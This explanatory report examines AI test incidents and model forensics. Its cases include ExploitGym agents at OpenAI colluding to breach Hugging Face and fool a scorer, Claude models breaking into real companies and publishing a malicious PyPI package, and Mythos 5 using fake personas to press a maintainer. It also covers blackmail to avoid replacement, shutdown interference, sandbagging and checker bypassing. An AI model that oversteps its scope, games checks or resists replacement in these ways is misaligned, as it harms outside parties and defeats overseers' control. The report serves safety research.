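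After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, that rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products instead of the short, generic prompts the company uses to test research models. OpenAI attributes the drop to ChatGPT's harness in one passage and Codex's in another. It doesn't say which model it tested. It had deactivated the research model in July, so the result may come from a different one.

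This is the best evidence in the case for changing the environment first. If the effect holds for the research model, a better prompt and harness might have prevented most of the attacks on infrastructure without any retraining. But a system prompt, such as the one in Codex that encourages the model to stay within bounds, works only as long as the model follows it. METR found that the ExploitGym agents' prompt already clearly told them to use only the intended weakness, yet they spent days looking for ways around that rule.

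A 100-fold reduction can also leave a problem when a company runs many agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in July. If 5% of 20,000 agents, or 1,000, would compromise infrastructure under the short prompt, about ten still would with the better harness. In July, a single agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them for all the others.

### What the agents knew and wanted

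OpenAI describes the attack as reward hacking, in which agents tried to steal the solutions to their tasks. METR, however, found that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They hesitated to use this method because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent most of their joint effort trying to fool this scorer, including by trying to tamper with the records of their own actions. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

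OpenAI had never turned on such a check. According to METR, the agents could have got full marks just by submitting the flags they had calculated. With that information, they might have left Hugging Face alone, and OpenAI would have had inflated test scores instead of a security breach.

METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. Most agents had several motives. When the model had to pick a main one, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. METR did not check these labels closely and considers the two motives hard to separate, so OpenAI's description is incomplete rather than wrong.

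Some agents even volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task, so that other agents could learn about the scorer. This doesn't fit well with ordinary reward hacking, because an agent that sacrifices its own task isn't trying to earn its own reward. One researcher suggested to METR that the agents' training in teamwork may explain it. Another possible explanation is that the agents thought they had little to lose, since some of them already believed that the scorer would fail them.

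The agents also knew that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote "However task impossible, peers doing it." METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. This is misalignment rather than a mistake, and the evidence for it is much stronger than in the Codex deletions.

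A few agents held back. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it continued to explore them. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account, a second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first dropped the idea. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

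None of these agents told a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered it. Some of these thought reporting was not part of their task, some saw no way to do it, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead. Giving agents a way to report problems would be an easy change to the environment, but it would have achieved little on its own here because so few agents thought of reporting anything.

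### A "rare and unexpected confluence"

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It names impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that led other models away from their goal.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for calling this "rare". In late July, it said its review had so far found nothing else of comparable scale or severity, only a few accounts on other services that its models had accessed in other tests. Most of the agents launched in July never joined the message board. A breach this serious required hundreds of cooperating agents with large budgets, as well as a previously unknown flaw.

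The word "unexpected" is harder to defend. By May 8, agents in training had been given tasks they could not complete. By May 12 they had sent each other messages, and on May 26 staff saw them accessing the internet, which was forbidden. OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence. The three events also weren't independent, because agents looked for help when their tasks were impossible, and a persistent model was more likely to find it. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

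The phrase also makes the incident sound more accidental than OpenAI's findings do. Bad luck may explain the scale of the breach, but it does not explain the attempt. If training had made probing and serious communication more common, similar agents were likely to try something similar the next time a task was impossible.

### Would a question about the models have changed the restart?

The worse incident in July does not show that the model was the cause, even though OpenAI had repaired the environment and left the model alone. The repair left another flaw open, so it may have failed because it was incomplete, not because the model was the same. The research model had also trained while the first message board existed, so the earlier environment partly shaped its behavior in July. Nobody ran a different model on the rebuilt server for comparison.

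A stricter repair to the environment could have worked without any understanding of the models. If OpenAI had removed Artifactory on July 6 instead of July 20, the agents would have lost both their meeting place and the route they took to the internet. Someone who favors repairing the environment first can fairly say that OpenAI didn't repair enough of it.

It is hard to know how much repair is enough. Artifactory was useful, and OpenAI said in July that its stricter controls slowed down its research, so on July 6 it would have needed a good reason to give the server up. The agents' transcripts contained that reason. Blocking a flaw is a sensible repair if one agent has stumbled on it. But if many agents are cooperating to find any way around tasks they can't solve, they will eventually find another flaw, and the tests should wait for a sealed network, a different model or a different set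 of tasks. Responders could not tell from the server alone which was happening, so even a team that intended to repair only the environment had a practical reason to ask why the agents had attacked it.

The case also tests the idea that investigators leave out the model because they don't own it. In the first week of July, OpenAI owned the model, the server, the test and the transcripts, and its investigation still stopped at the login and the flaw, so lack of ownership can't have been the obstacle. The wish to look good in public can't explain much either, since nobody outside the company was going to read the findings. Pressure to continue testing may have played a part.

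Rasmussen's conditions fit better, because the responders had a familiar fault and a cure they could apply in two days. OpenAI's diagnosis also suggests that people look within their own field, as Cedergren and Petersen saw among railway investigators. The company concluded that such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. In early July, it had treated the takeover of Artifactory as a security incident and chosen its repairs accordingly.

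## Test incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute: from misconfiguration to training

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 23, 2026, it began reviewing 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found that Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The two that Anthropic managed to contact before publishing had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, attributes them mainly to a fault in the test setup. In September the company published another analysis, which traced the causes as far back as a decision about how to train one of the models.

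### The open connection

Irregular, an outside testing company, ran the test environment in all three cases. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises like those in ExploitGym, with fictional companies as the targets. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had a live connection because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. Neither company noticed until the review.

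The open connection passes NASA's test for a cause, and Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened on an isolated network. The prompt contributed too. It set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, and its false statement that the models had no internet access gave them a reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) asks the company's testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if somebody has left a connection open.

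Anthropic had also switched off the filters it ships with its public models, and it says those filters would have blocked the attacks. With so many faults in the setup, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

### What the models did when the systems looked real

In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag on its assigned target and came across a real company with nearly the same name. It took login details and user data, and in at least one run it deleted a user's account. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, but this never led it to stop.

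Claude Mythos 5 read in a document inside its exercise that the fictional company's staff installed a certain Python package. No such package existed on PyPI, the public site where most Python software comes from, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name. It needed an account to do this, and the account required an email address. Getting an email address seemed to require a phone number, so the model tried to get money to pay for one. Eventually it found a free email service that worked. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that system's credentials to get into the company's database.

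Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it took the year shown on the computers, 2026, as a sign of staging.

An internal research model, the newest of the three, lost its target when that machine shut down automatically. It then scanned about 9,000 other machines and broke into one company's system. It stopped later, after identifying the company as real.

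So the July report already contained a good deal of evidence about the models. Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5 had behaved badly and promised more training. It also cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better, since the newest one had stopped. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reads the same account less hopefully. It treats Claude's conduct as another case of what had happened at OpenAI, where models carried on after noticing in their own reasoning that something was wrong.

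### What the reruns found

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026), Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changed what the models saw, and counted how often they continued.

| Model | July account | Result of the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Continued although it knew the company was real | More proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut its activity against the company from 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero |
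| Mythos 5 | Believed the internet was simulated | Signs that the internet was real changed what it wrote but not what it did |
| Internal research model | Stopped when it realised the company was real | Stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of reruns |

The research model's result removes most of the support for the hopeful suggestion made in July. The model might have stopped later in some of those reruns, but the original transcript seems to have been lucky.

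If Mythos 5 attacked real systems only because it mistakenly believed they were fake, better evidence that they were real should have stopped it. In reruns, Anthropic added such evidence at the point where the model was settling on the malicious package. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. Only an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet kept it from uploading there. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

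Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the incident's commands, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that it was dealing with real systems at about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It also calls the models reckless, meaning that they were willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic now says that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because its only evidence was what Claude had written.

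This is still a less clear case of misalignment than the Hugging Face attack, in which agents wrote that they were out of scope. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, and found only weak hints of hidden doubt when it tried to read the model's internal state.

Closing the connection would have stopped all three models without revealing that they had different problems. Opus 4.7 needed a clear statement of what it was allowed to touch. Mythos 5 could explain away a good deal of evidence. The research model mostly seems to have needed a way to stop, because when Anthropic offered it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it quit in every rerun that started from the point where it lost its target. Adding that command is a simple change to the environment, and the idea came from studying the model.

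A fourth incident, from January 2026, suggests that the same repair is overdue. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run and also broke into an outsider's machine. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

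The September analysis also includes the best evidence so far that the choice of model matters, though *Replication of Agentic Security Events* had found that swapping models changed little. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built so that the only solution was outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and the smaller Sonnet 5 in 12%. Another AI model ran these simulations and tried to provoke bad behavior, so the exact rates mean little, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to the exercise.

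### The training of Mythos 5

Anthropic's findings differed from OpenAI's when it searched its training records for the source of the biased reasoning. Mild forms appeared in roughly 2 to 4% of training attempts and did not become more common as training went on, so the scoring probably wasn't rewarding them consistently. However, in some faulty computer tasks where the intended solution was missing, Mythos 5 guessed passwords or paid with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was only in a sandbox. It was in a sandbox, but a model that has practised mainly in simulations may assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure.

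The more important finding was that Anthropic had developed practice tasks to teach a model where to stop, which it calls alignment environments, but left them out of the released Mythos 5's training. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the job impossible, and the model earns its reward only by accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this sort and another without them. The version without them also lost reward for asking unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic had weak evidence that the practice tasks made models lazy, so it released the version without them.

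Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that the omission was a mistake, and thinks it probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behavior. In the invented shop, the sixth link was training that rewarded finishing the task more than stopping to ask. Anthropic has described a very similar real decision, made for the understandable reason that people preferred the result.

The supporting experiment is fairly good. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through this stage of training and continued training it on a broader set of the practice tasks. It then scored biased reasoning in simulations from 1 (best) to 10. The midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1, and the copy trained on the broader set 2.8. Because both later models started from the same midway copy, comparing them provides much stronger evidence than comparing two unrelated models.

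It doesn't show that the few tasks available at the time would have prevented the PyPI attack, since the copy received a wider set. Biased reasoning can't be the whole explanation either, because Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 on the same scale but took severely harmful actions in only 21% of the simulated exercises. Anthropic says it found no single root cause.

Anthropic also suspected reward hacking as a cause. For the August post, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the resulting model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the production models did. This shows that rewarding enough cheating can produce a model that attacks in this way. It is not yet known whether a smaller amount of rewarded cheating shaped Mythos 5.

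It is easier to file a repair ticket for a faulty training task than for a model's disposition. In April, before any of these incidents came to light, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty, and readmitted those only after repair. However, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

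The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report*, from August 4, covers a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project, created fake people online, and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

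GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one run. According to OpenAI (2026), Sol registered accounts with outside internet services and used a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left in public. It also exposed a server carrying attack code to the internet, though the setup didn't work. The prompt named the networks agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it didn't explain what they could do on the open internet. AISI named this omission as a potential contributing cause. The legal news service Out-Law counts five possible factors in AISI's technical report.

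Unclear instructions plausibly explain Sol's behavior, but probably only in part. OpenAI's system card had described a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed, and a gap in the instructions is most harmful when a model has that habit. OpenAI's August post doesn't mention the habit. The changes it announces concern external testing, such as agreeing on scope, isolation and monitoring. The post also reports that an OpenAI model broke into a real website during one of Irregular's exercises, "mistaking it" for part of the simulation. Anthropic had given much the same explanation for Claude in July, before testing that explanation.

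The instructions explain less of Mythos 5's behavior. No agent had clear rules for using the internet. Yet Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of 35, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The comparison is rough, because agents in later runs could find what earlier ones had left online. Some prompts were also faulty and led the agent to believe it had no permitted way to solve the task, but AISI saw the same conduct in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

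AISI's case is also a check on Anthropic's first explanation, from July, which stressed that Claude had attacked real systems after its prompt said there was no internet connection. AISI had opened the connection deliberately, and Mythos 5 still attacked real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied the model for AISI in simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often argued, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. The false sentence in Anthropic's prompt may have encouraged this kind of reasoning, but it can't be its main source.

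Like Anthropic, AISI improved its sandboxes and monitoring first and then turned to alignment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published in October, addresses alignment as "an additional dimension" of the incident. Anthropic released its own study of the case on the same day. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models did better. Newer models may be better trained, or they may be quicker to notice a test, in which case the improvement might not carry over to real work.

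### What allowed the search to continue

Anthropic already had the model, the transcripts and the training records in July, but it also needed time to analyze them. It published its first account six days after finding the incidents, and it says its wish to disclose them quickly limited the analysis.

Outside attention probably helped. PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) appeared a day after the first report, and AISI's account of Mythos 5 followed within the week. Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, which has since agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the disclosures. However, Anthropic had been talking to METR before the publicity and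 might have continued without it.

Self-interest is a weaker explanation here than it was for Amazon, because a company protecting its product would be unlikely to volunteer that it had released the less aligned of two versions. But Mythos 5.1 was already out by then and performed better in the tests, which must have made the admission easier.

| | Anthropic | AISI | A company that only uses the model |
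|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 481 million to search | 122 runs of its own test | Its own logs, if it kept them |
| A model to rerun | Many models, including copies from partway through training | The models it tests, with some safeguards off | Usually the public version, while the developer still offers it |
| Training records, and the means to train a variant | Yes | No | No |
| Outside attention | News coverage, AISI and METR | News coverage and Anthropic's parallel study | Little, unless the loss is spectacular |

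AISI's position is more encouraging for a company like the shop, because AISI learned a lot about how Mythos 5 justified its actions without having trained the model. The shop could fill a spare server with fake customer data, repeat the cleanup request fifty times, and find out how often the agent guesses. But it could never discover that way that a developer had dropped a set of practice tasks from training and that staff had preferred the result, which Mythos 5's users know only because Anthropic chose to tell them.

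## How to test whether the model's behaviour was a cause

Suppose the shop repeats its cleanup request fifty times on a spare server, and the agent deletes the customer database in twenty of the runs. The shop now knows that the deletion wasn't a one-off, but not why the agent does it. The agent may assume the data is old because of the year in the database's name. It may notice that the data could be live and delete it anyway, because checking takes longer. Or it may have worked out that it is on a spare server where deletions do no harm, in which case the fifty runs reveal little about the original deletion.

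Researchers call the work of separating such explanations model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, a post that accompanies a paper on the subject, explains why this matters in practice with the example of an agent that deletes the code monitoring it. If the agent was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the agent meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection.

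Whether an agent's action was a mistake or misalignment depends on what the model recognised when it acted. This is a separate question from whether the model was a cause. An agent that habitually guesses may make only innocent mistakes, but the habit is still a model-level cause. An investigator who establishes that a mistake was innocent therefore still needs to check whether the model's behaviour helped cause the incident.

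### Why the action alone proves little

Several motives can produce the same action. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives the example of a model that interferes with its own shutdown much less often than other models. It may care less about its own survival, or it may be less inclined to interfere with any process people have set up. Both explanations fit the lower rate, but they predict different behaviour when something other than a shutdown threatens the model.

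Asking the model is not enough to establish whether its behaviour was a cause. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The chain of thought often didn't help either, because many models cheated without writing anything about it. Opus 4.7 chooses how much reasoning to write before each action, and it rarely wrote any before the actions AISI classed as cheating. Even a full chain of thought can mislead. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found cases where the written reasoning did not match how the model reached its answer, even without prompts designed to cause this.

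Investigators can't replay the incident exactly. A model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same model with the same instructions may delete a database in one run and ask a question in the next. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work that describes this as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. Repeated runs can therefore show how often the model acts this way under given conditions, but not what happened in the run that did the damage.

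### Saving the evidence before the repair

Repairs often remove the conditions needed for a rerun. Once the shop has narrowed its token's permissions, restored the database and given it a better name, the server is no longer in the state the agent encountered.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends keeping at least the full history of messages between the agent and its tools, and a snapshot of the files. The shop should also note the exact version of the model and its settings, since it may be running a newer version by next month. *FALC* (2026), a model of the AI life cycle for forensic investigators, recommends looking for evidence from every stage of a system's life, whichever stage the suspected offence happened in. For an agent, those stages include training, as OpenAI's search of its old training runs showed.

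Outside services are harder to preserve, because a live website the agent consulted may have changed since the incident. Investigators can have another language model imitate the missing replies, as OpenAI did when it simulated tools for its Codex tests. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a related Google DeepMind method called Gram turns a test run in which a model misbehaved into a fixed environment with scripted tool responses, so that researchers can repeat the run and remove conditions from it. When they clarified the rules or removed explicit threats, sabotage by Google's Gemini models fell almost to zero.

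### From written reasoning to an experiment

The chain of thought is poor proof of why a model acted, but it is a good source of hypotheses. For *Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the post, researchers built six environments in which models do something worrying, read the models' reasoning to form hypotheses, and then changed the environments to test them. Because nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, they accept an explanation only when several independent experiments support it.

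Aditya and Gerson, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, show why the second step matters. They asked models to improve an email seeking money from investors. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, was using the product to track an ethnic minority. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, added its concerns to the email in 65% of runs. Its reasoning mentioned ethics, the law, and the risk to investors, often together.

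The researchers first replaced the review with a dull one, and the warnings stopped. Then they removed one kind of content at a time. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate from 65% to 35%, a drop about three times as large as removing any other kind produced. But ethics was not the reason the model cited most often, so an investigator who counted the stated reasons would have picked the wrong one.

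Ethical concern doesn't fully explain the warnings either. The model added them in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, 23% when it was going to a regulator, and 11% when it was going to landlords. If the model had been responding only to the surveillance, it would presumably have warned the regulator often. The researchers infer that the recipient's financial stake also mattered.

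The usual advice is to change one condition at a time, but this can miss a cause. Moving the company's client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself. After the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, the same change lowered the rate from 18% to 13%. In the shop's case, the year in the database's name and the instruction not to bother the staff might each be enough to cause the deletion. Removing only one would then change very little, and the shop could wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

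An edit can also change too little or too much. If the shop deletes the instruction not to bother the staff but leaves a line telling the agent to work independently, it has hardly tested anything. If the shop renames the database "customers_live", the new name removes the misleading year but also adds a warning, so the shop can't tell which of the two stopped the deletion.

### How many reruns, and compared with what

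Järviniemi and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on a much larger scale, varying 12 conditions across 11 environments and 23 models in more than 600,000 runs. Instructions about whether to act independently or consult people had some of the largest effects, so the shop's instruction not to bother the staff is an obvious candidate to change in its first rerun.

The researchers measure effects in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Odds reflect that a rise from 1% to 5% is a far bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%, though both are four percentage points. In the email experiment, removing the ethical content divided the odds of a warning by about 3.4.

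Circular analysis uses the same runs to choose a setup and to test it, which can point to a false cause. Suppose an investigator can't reproduce an incident and keeps adjusting the setup until the model misbehaves. The investigator then removes one condition, the misbehaviour becomes rarer, and the condition looks like the cause. But the investigator chose that setup because it happened to produce the misbehaviour, so almost any change would probably have lowered the rate. The incident is also a selected case, because nobody investigates runs in which nothing went wrong. The safest baseline is a fresh set of runs under the original conditions, excluding the incident itself.

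Rare behaviour takes many runs to study. If a model does something 13% of the time, an investigator needs 22 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Five runs would miss it about half the time, so not seeing it in five runs is weak evidence that the model doesn't do it. For an 80% chance of detecting that a change has halved the rate, the investigator needs roughly 320 runs with the change and 320 without it.

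### A model that avoided its work

The researchers found a rate of 13% for Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, in a case that *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes step by step. The model had to add a type checker, which finds places where a program handles the wrong kind of data, to a software library. The checker had to run automatically before anyone could commit a change, meaning save it to the project's official history. The model then had to commit one small file.

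The library already contained many type errors, so the new checker blocked the commit. The model could either fix them all or get its file past the checker by breaking its instructions. It broke its instructions in 13% of runs. In its reasoning, it wrote that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes argued that its approach was more proper than the user's.

The researchers first tested whether the model was avoiding work or had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there was less work to avoid, and the rate did fall smoothly as they reduced the number of type errors. If it had misunderstood and believed it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes give that answer when asked what somebody else ought to do in the same position, but it never did. Both results suggest laziness, which *Model Incrimination* more carefully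 calls a disposition towards less effortful courses of action.

The researchers next tested whether the model knew that the user would object. A model that knows it has cheated has a reason to hide it, so they let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. One option was broad enough to expose the shortcut, and one was too narrow. If the model was hiding something, it should have picked the narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the job properly, but the researchers never saw this.

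The researchers conclude that the laziness is real and that they have no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they say they could easily be wrong. The model may have suspected a test, or failed to see what the choice of review meant. It may also have been willing to cut a corner but not to cover it up, as many people are. The researchers generally advise treating a confirmed prediction as strong evidence and a failed one as weak, since failures often come from badly built tests. This is sensible for a single experiment, but as a habit it would make suspicion very hard to refute. A better remedy, which the post also mentions, is a positive control. Running the same test on a model known to hide its shortcuts would show whether the test can detect hiding.

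80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) does describe concealment in another case. A model obtained the answer key to its own test, then deliberately made its answer worse because it reasoned that a perfect score might give it away. This behaviour is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

The type errors were an environmental cause of Kimi's shortcuts, since Kimi took fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors. A post-mortem could truthfully report that somebody had put a strict type checker on a library that wasn't ready for it. But the same experiment also revealed Kimi's disposition to avoid the work, because a model without that disposition would have fixed the errors however many there were.

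### Alarming acts with dull explanations

Investigators have good reason to be cautious about attributing an incident to a model's behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases of worrying behaviour for which researchers later found a more innocent explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results when the real ones contained defamatory claims about Anthropic, which looked like loyalty to its maker. In fact, the model had mistaken the claims for an attempt to plant false instructions, which it had been trained to ignore. In another study, models solving maths problems disabled the mechanism that was going to shut them down. The instructions had left it unclear whether the problems or the shutdown took priority, and the models stopped disabling the mechanism once this was clarified.

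The best-known case is a blackmail test, in which a model working with a fictional company's emails can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. In a version that Hopman and colleagues studied, the prompt told the model to consider "what that situation implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs with that instruction and 18% without it. Other researchers found that the sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on whether it blackmailed anyone.

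These cases show the risk of inferring a model's motives from its actions. They don't show how often worrying behavior is innocent, because they were chosen for the post to illustrate that risk. Some of the explanations are also disputed. Aditya and Gerson concluded that confusion about the instructions fully explained why OpenAI's o3 model deliberately did badly on a test. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Why Did My Model Do That?* strongly disagreed and cited more thorough experiments, in which o3 had responded to the consequences of its score.

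An "innocent" explanation can also make the model's behaviour a cause. In one of the ten cases, Claude Mythos Preview took aggressive actions its users would not have approved of. The innocent explanation is that its drive to finish the task outweighed its concern about risk, which involves no malice but still places the cause in the model.

### Open or closed environment, model A or model B

The blackmail result doesn't show that the prompt was the real cause and the model had little to do with it. The shop's engineers could make the same mistake by arguing that the broad token caused the loss because a narrow one would have prevented it. To see why this is wrong, suppose the shop runs its cleanup request fifty times in each of four combinations. The agent has the broad token in the open environment and a token that covers only logs and temporary files in the closed one.

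| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Open environment | 20 attempts to delete the database, 20 losses | 1 attempt, 1 loss |
| Closed environment | 20 attempts, no losses | 1 attempt, no losses |

An engineer who tests only model A sees the losses fall from 20 to none when the token changes, and reports an environmental cause. If another engineer tests only the open environment, changing the model reduces the losses from 20 to one, and that engineer reports a model-level cause. Both are right, because the 20 losses required both a broad token and a model inclined to use it.

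The model's behaviour is also easiest to overlook in the closed row, where model A causes no losses but tries to delete the database just as often. Those attempts could succeed if the shop later gave the agent a wider token for another job.

An instruction in the prompt changes what the model decides, whereas an access token with narrow permissions blocks the command whatever the model decides. The effect of a prompt therefore depends partly on the model. If model A attempts the deletion in 20 runs with the instruction not to bother the staff and in five without it, the instruction is a cause. If model B attempts it once with the same instruction, the way model A responds to such instructions is also a cause.

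The email experiment has real numbers for most of such a table. Kimi K2.5 added warnings in 65% of runs with the disturbing legal review and in none with the dull one. DeepSeek v3.2, a model from another Chinese company, never added any, even with the disturbing review. So the warnings depended on both the document and the model. (Whether they were a fault is another matter, since many people would want an agent to speak up.)

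In the blackmail test, too, models blackmailed less often both when Hopman and colleagues edited the prompt and when Anthropic changed the training. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, blackmail fell from 65% to 19% after Anthropic trained a model on documents about the values it wants Claude to have and stories about AIs behaving admirably. The two experiments used different setups, so the sizes of their effects aren't comparable, but together they make it hard to argue that the prompt alone caused the blackmail.

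In a model swap, a large difference between A and B is good evidence that something about the model matters. But if B had also attempted the deletion 20 times, the shop could not have ruled out A's behaviour as a cause, because both models might have learned the same habit, as might the five models in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Even a large difference doesn't show what in the model is responsible, because two companies' models differ in almost everything. Comparing two versions of one model that differ in a single part of their training, as Anthropic did with copies of Mythos 5, comes much closer to identifying what is responsible.

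### What the cheating rates show

Existing comparisons across models are larger than any single company is likely to manage after an incident. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its cyber tests and found that every model sometimes tried to cheat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models in eight varied settings, some of which involved no coding. All the models exploited loopholes in how their tasks were specified, and xAI's Grok 4 was among those that did so most often.

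A study like this fills in a whole row of the two-by-two table. If the models are given the same tasks with similar harnesses and settings, a large difference between their rates must come mostly from the models.

It is harder to say what about the models is responsible. Capability doesn't seem to explain much, since AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less in its own cyber tests. AISI concluded that the details of training probably matter a lot, which is a reasonable inference, though it did not vary the training to check.

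A low rate can also mean different things. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, split the rate of harmful actions into two parts:

harmful-action rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

Here, a run reaches a decision if the model clearly takes the harmful action or clearly refuses it. Suppose two models each do harm in 4% of runs. The first reaches a decision in 80% of runs and takes the harmful action in 5% of those. The second reaches a decision in only 5% of runs, perhaps because it gets lost in its files, and takes the harmful action in 80% of those. The second will probably become much more dangerous as it gets better at navigating its environment. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model, in a simulated mailbox, its low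 rate of harm came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, and much less from refusals.

A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes an experiment on Claude models in which researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with noticing an evaluation. The model had blackmailed no one in 180 runs before the change, but did so in 13 runs afterwards. A low cheating rate alone therefore can't rule out that the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

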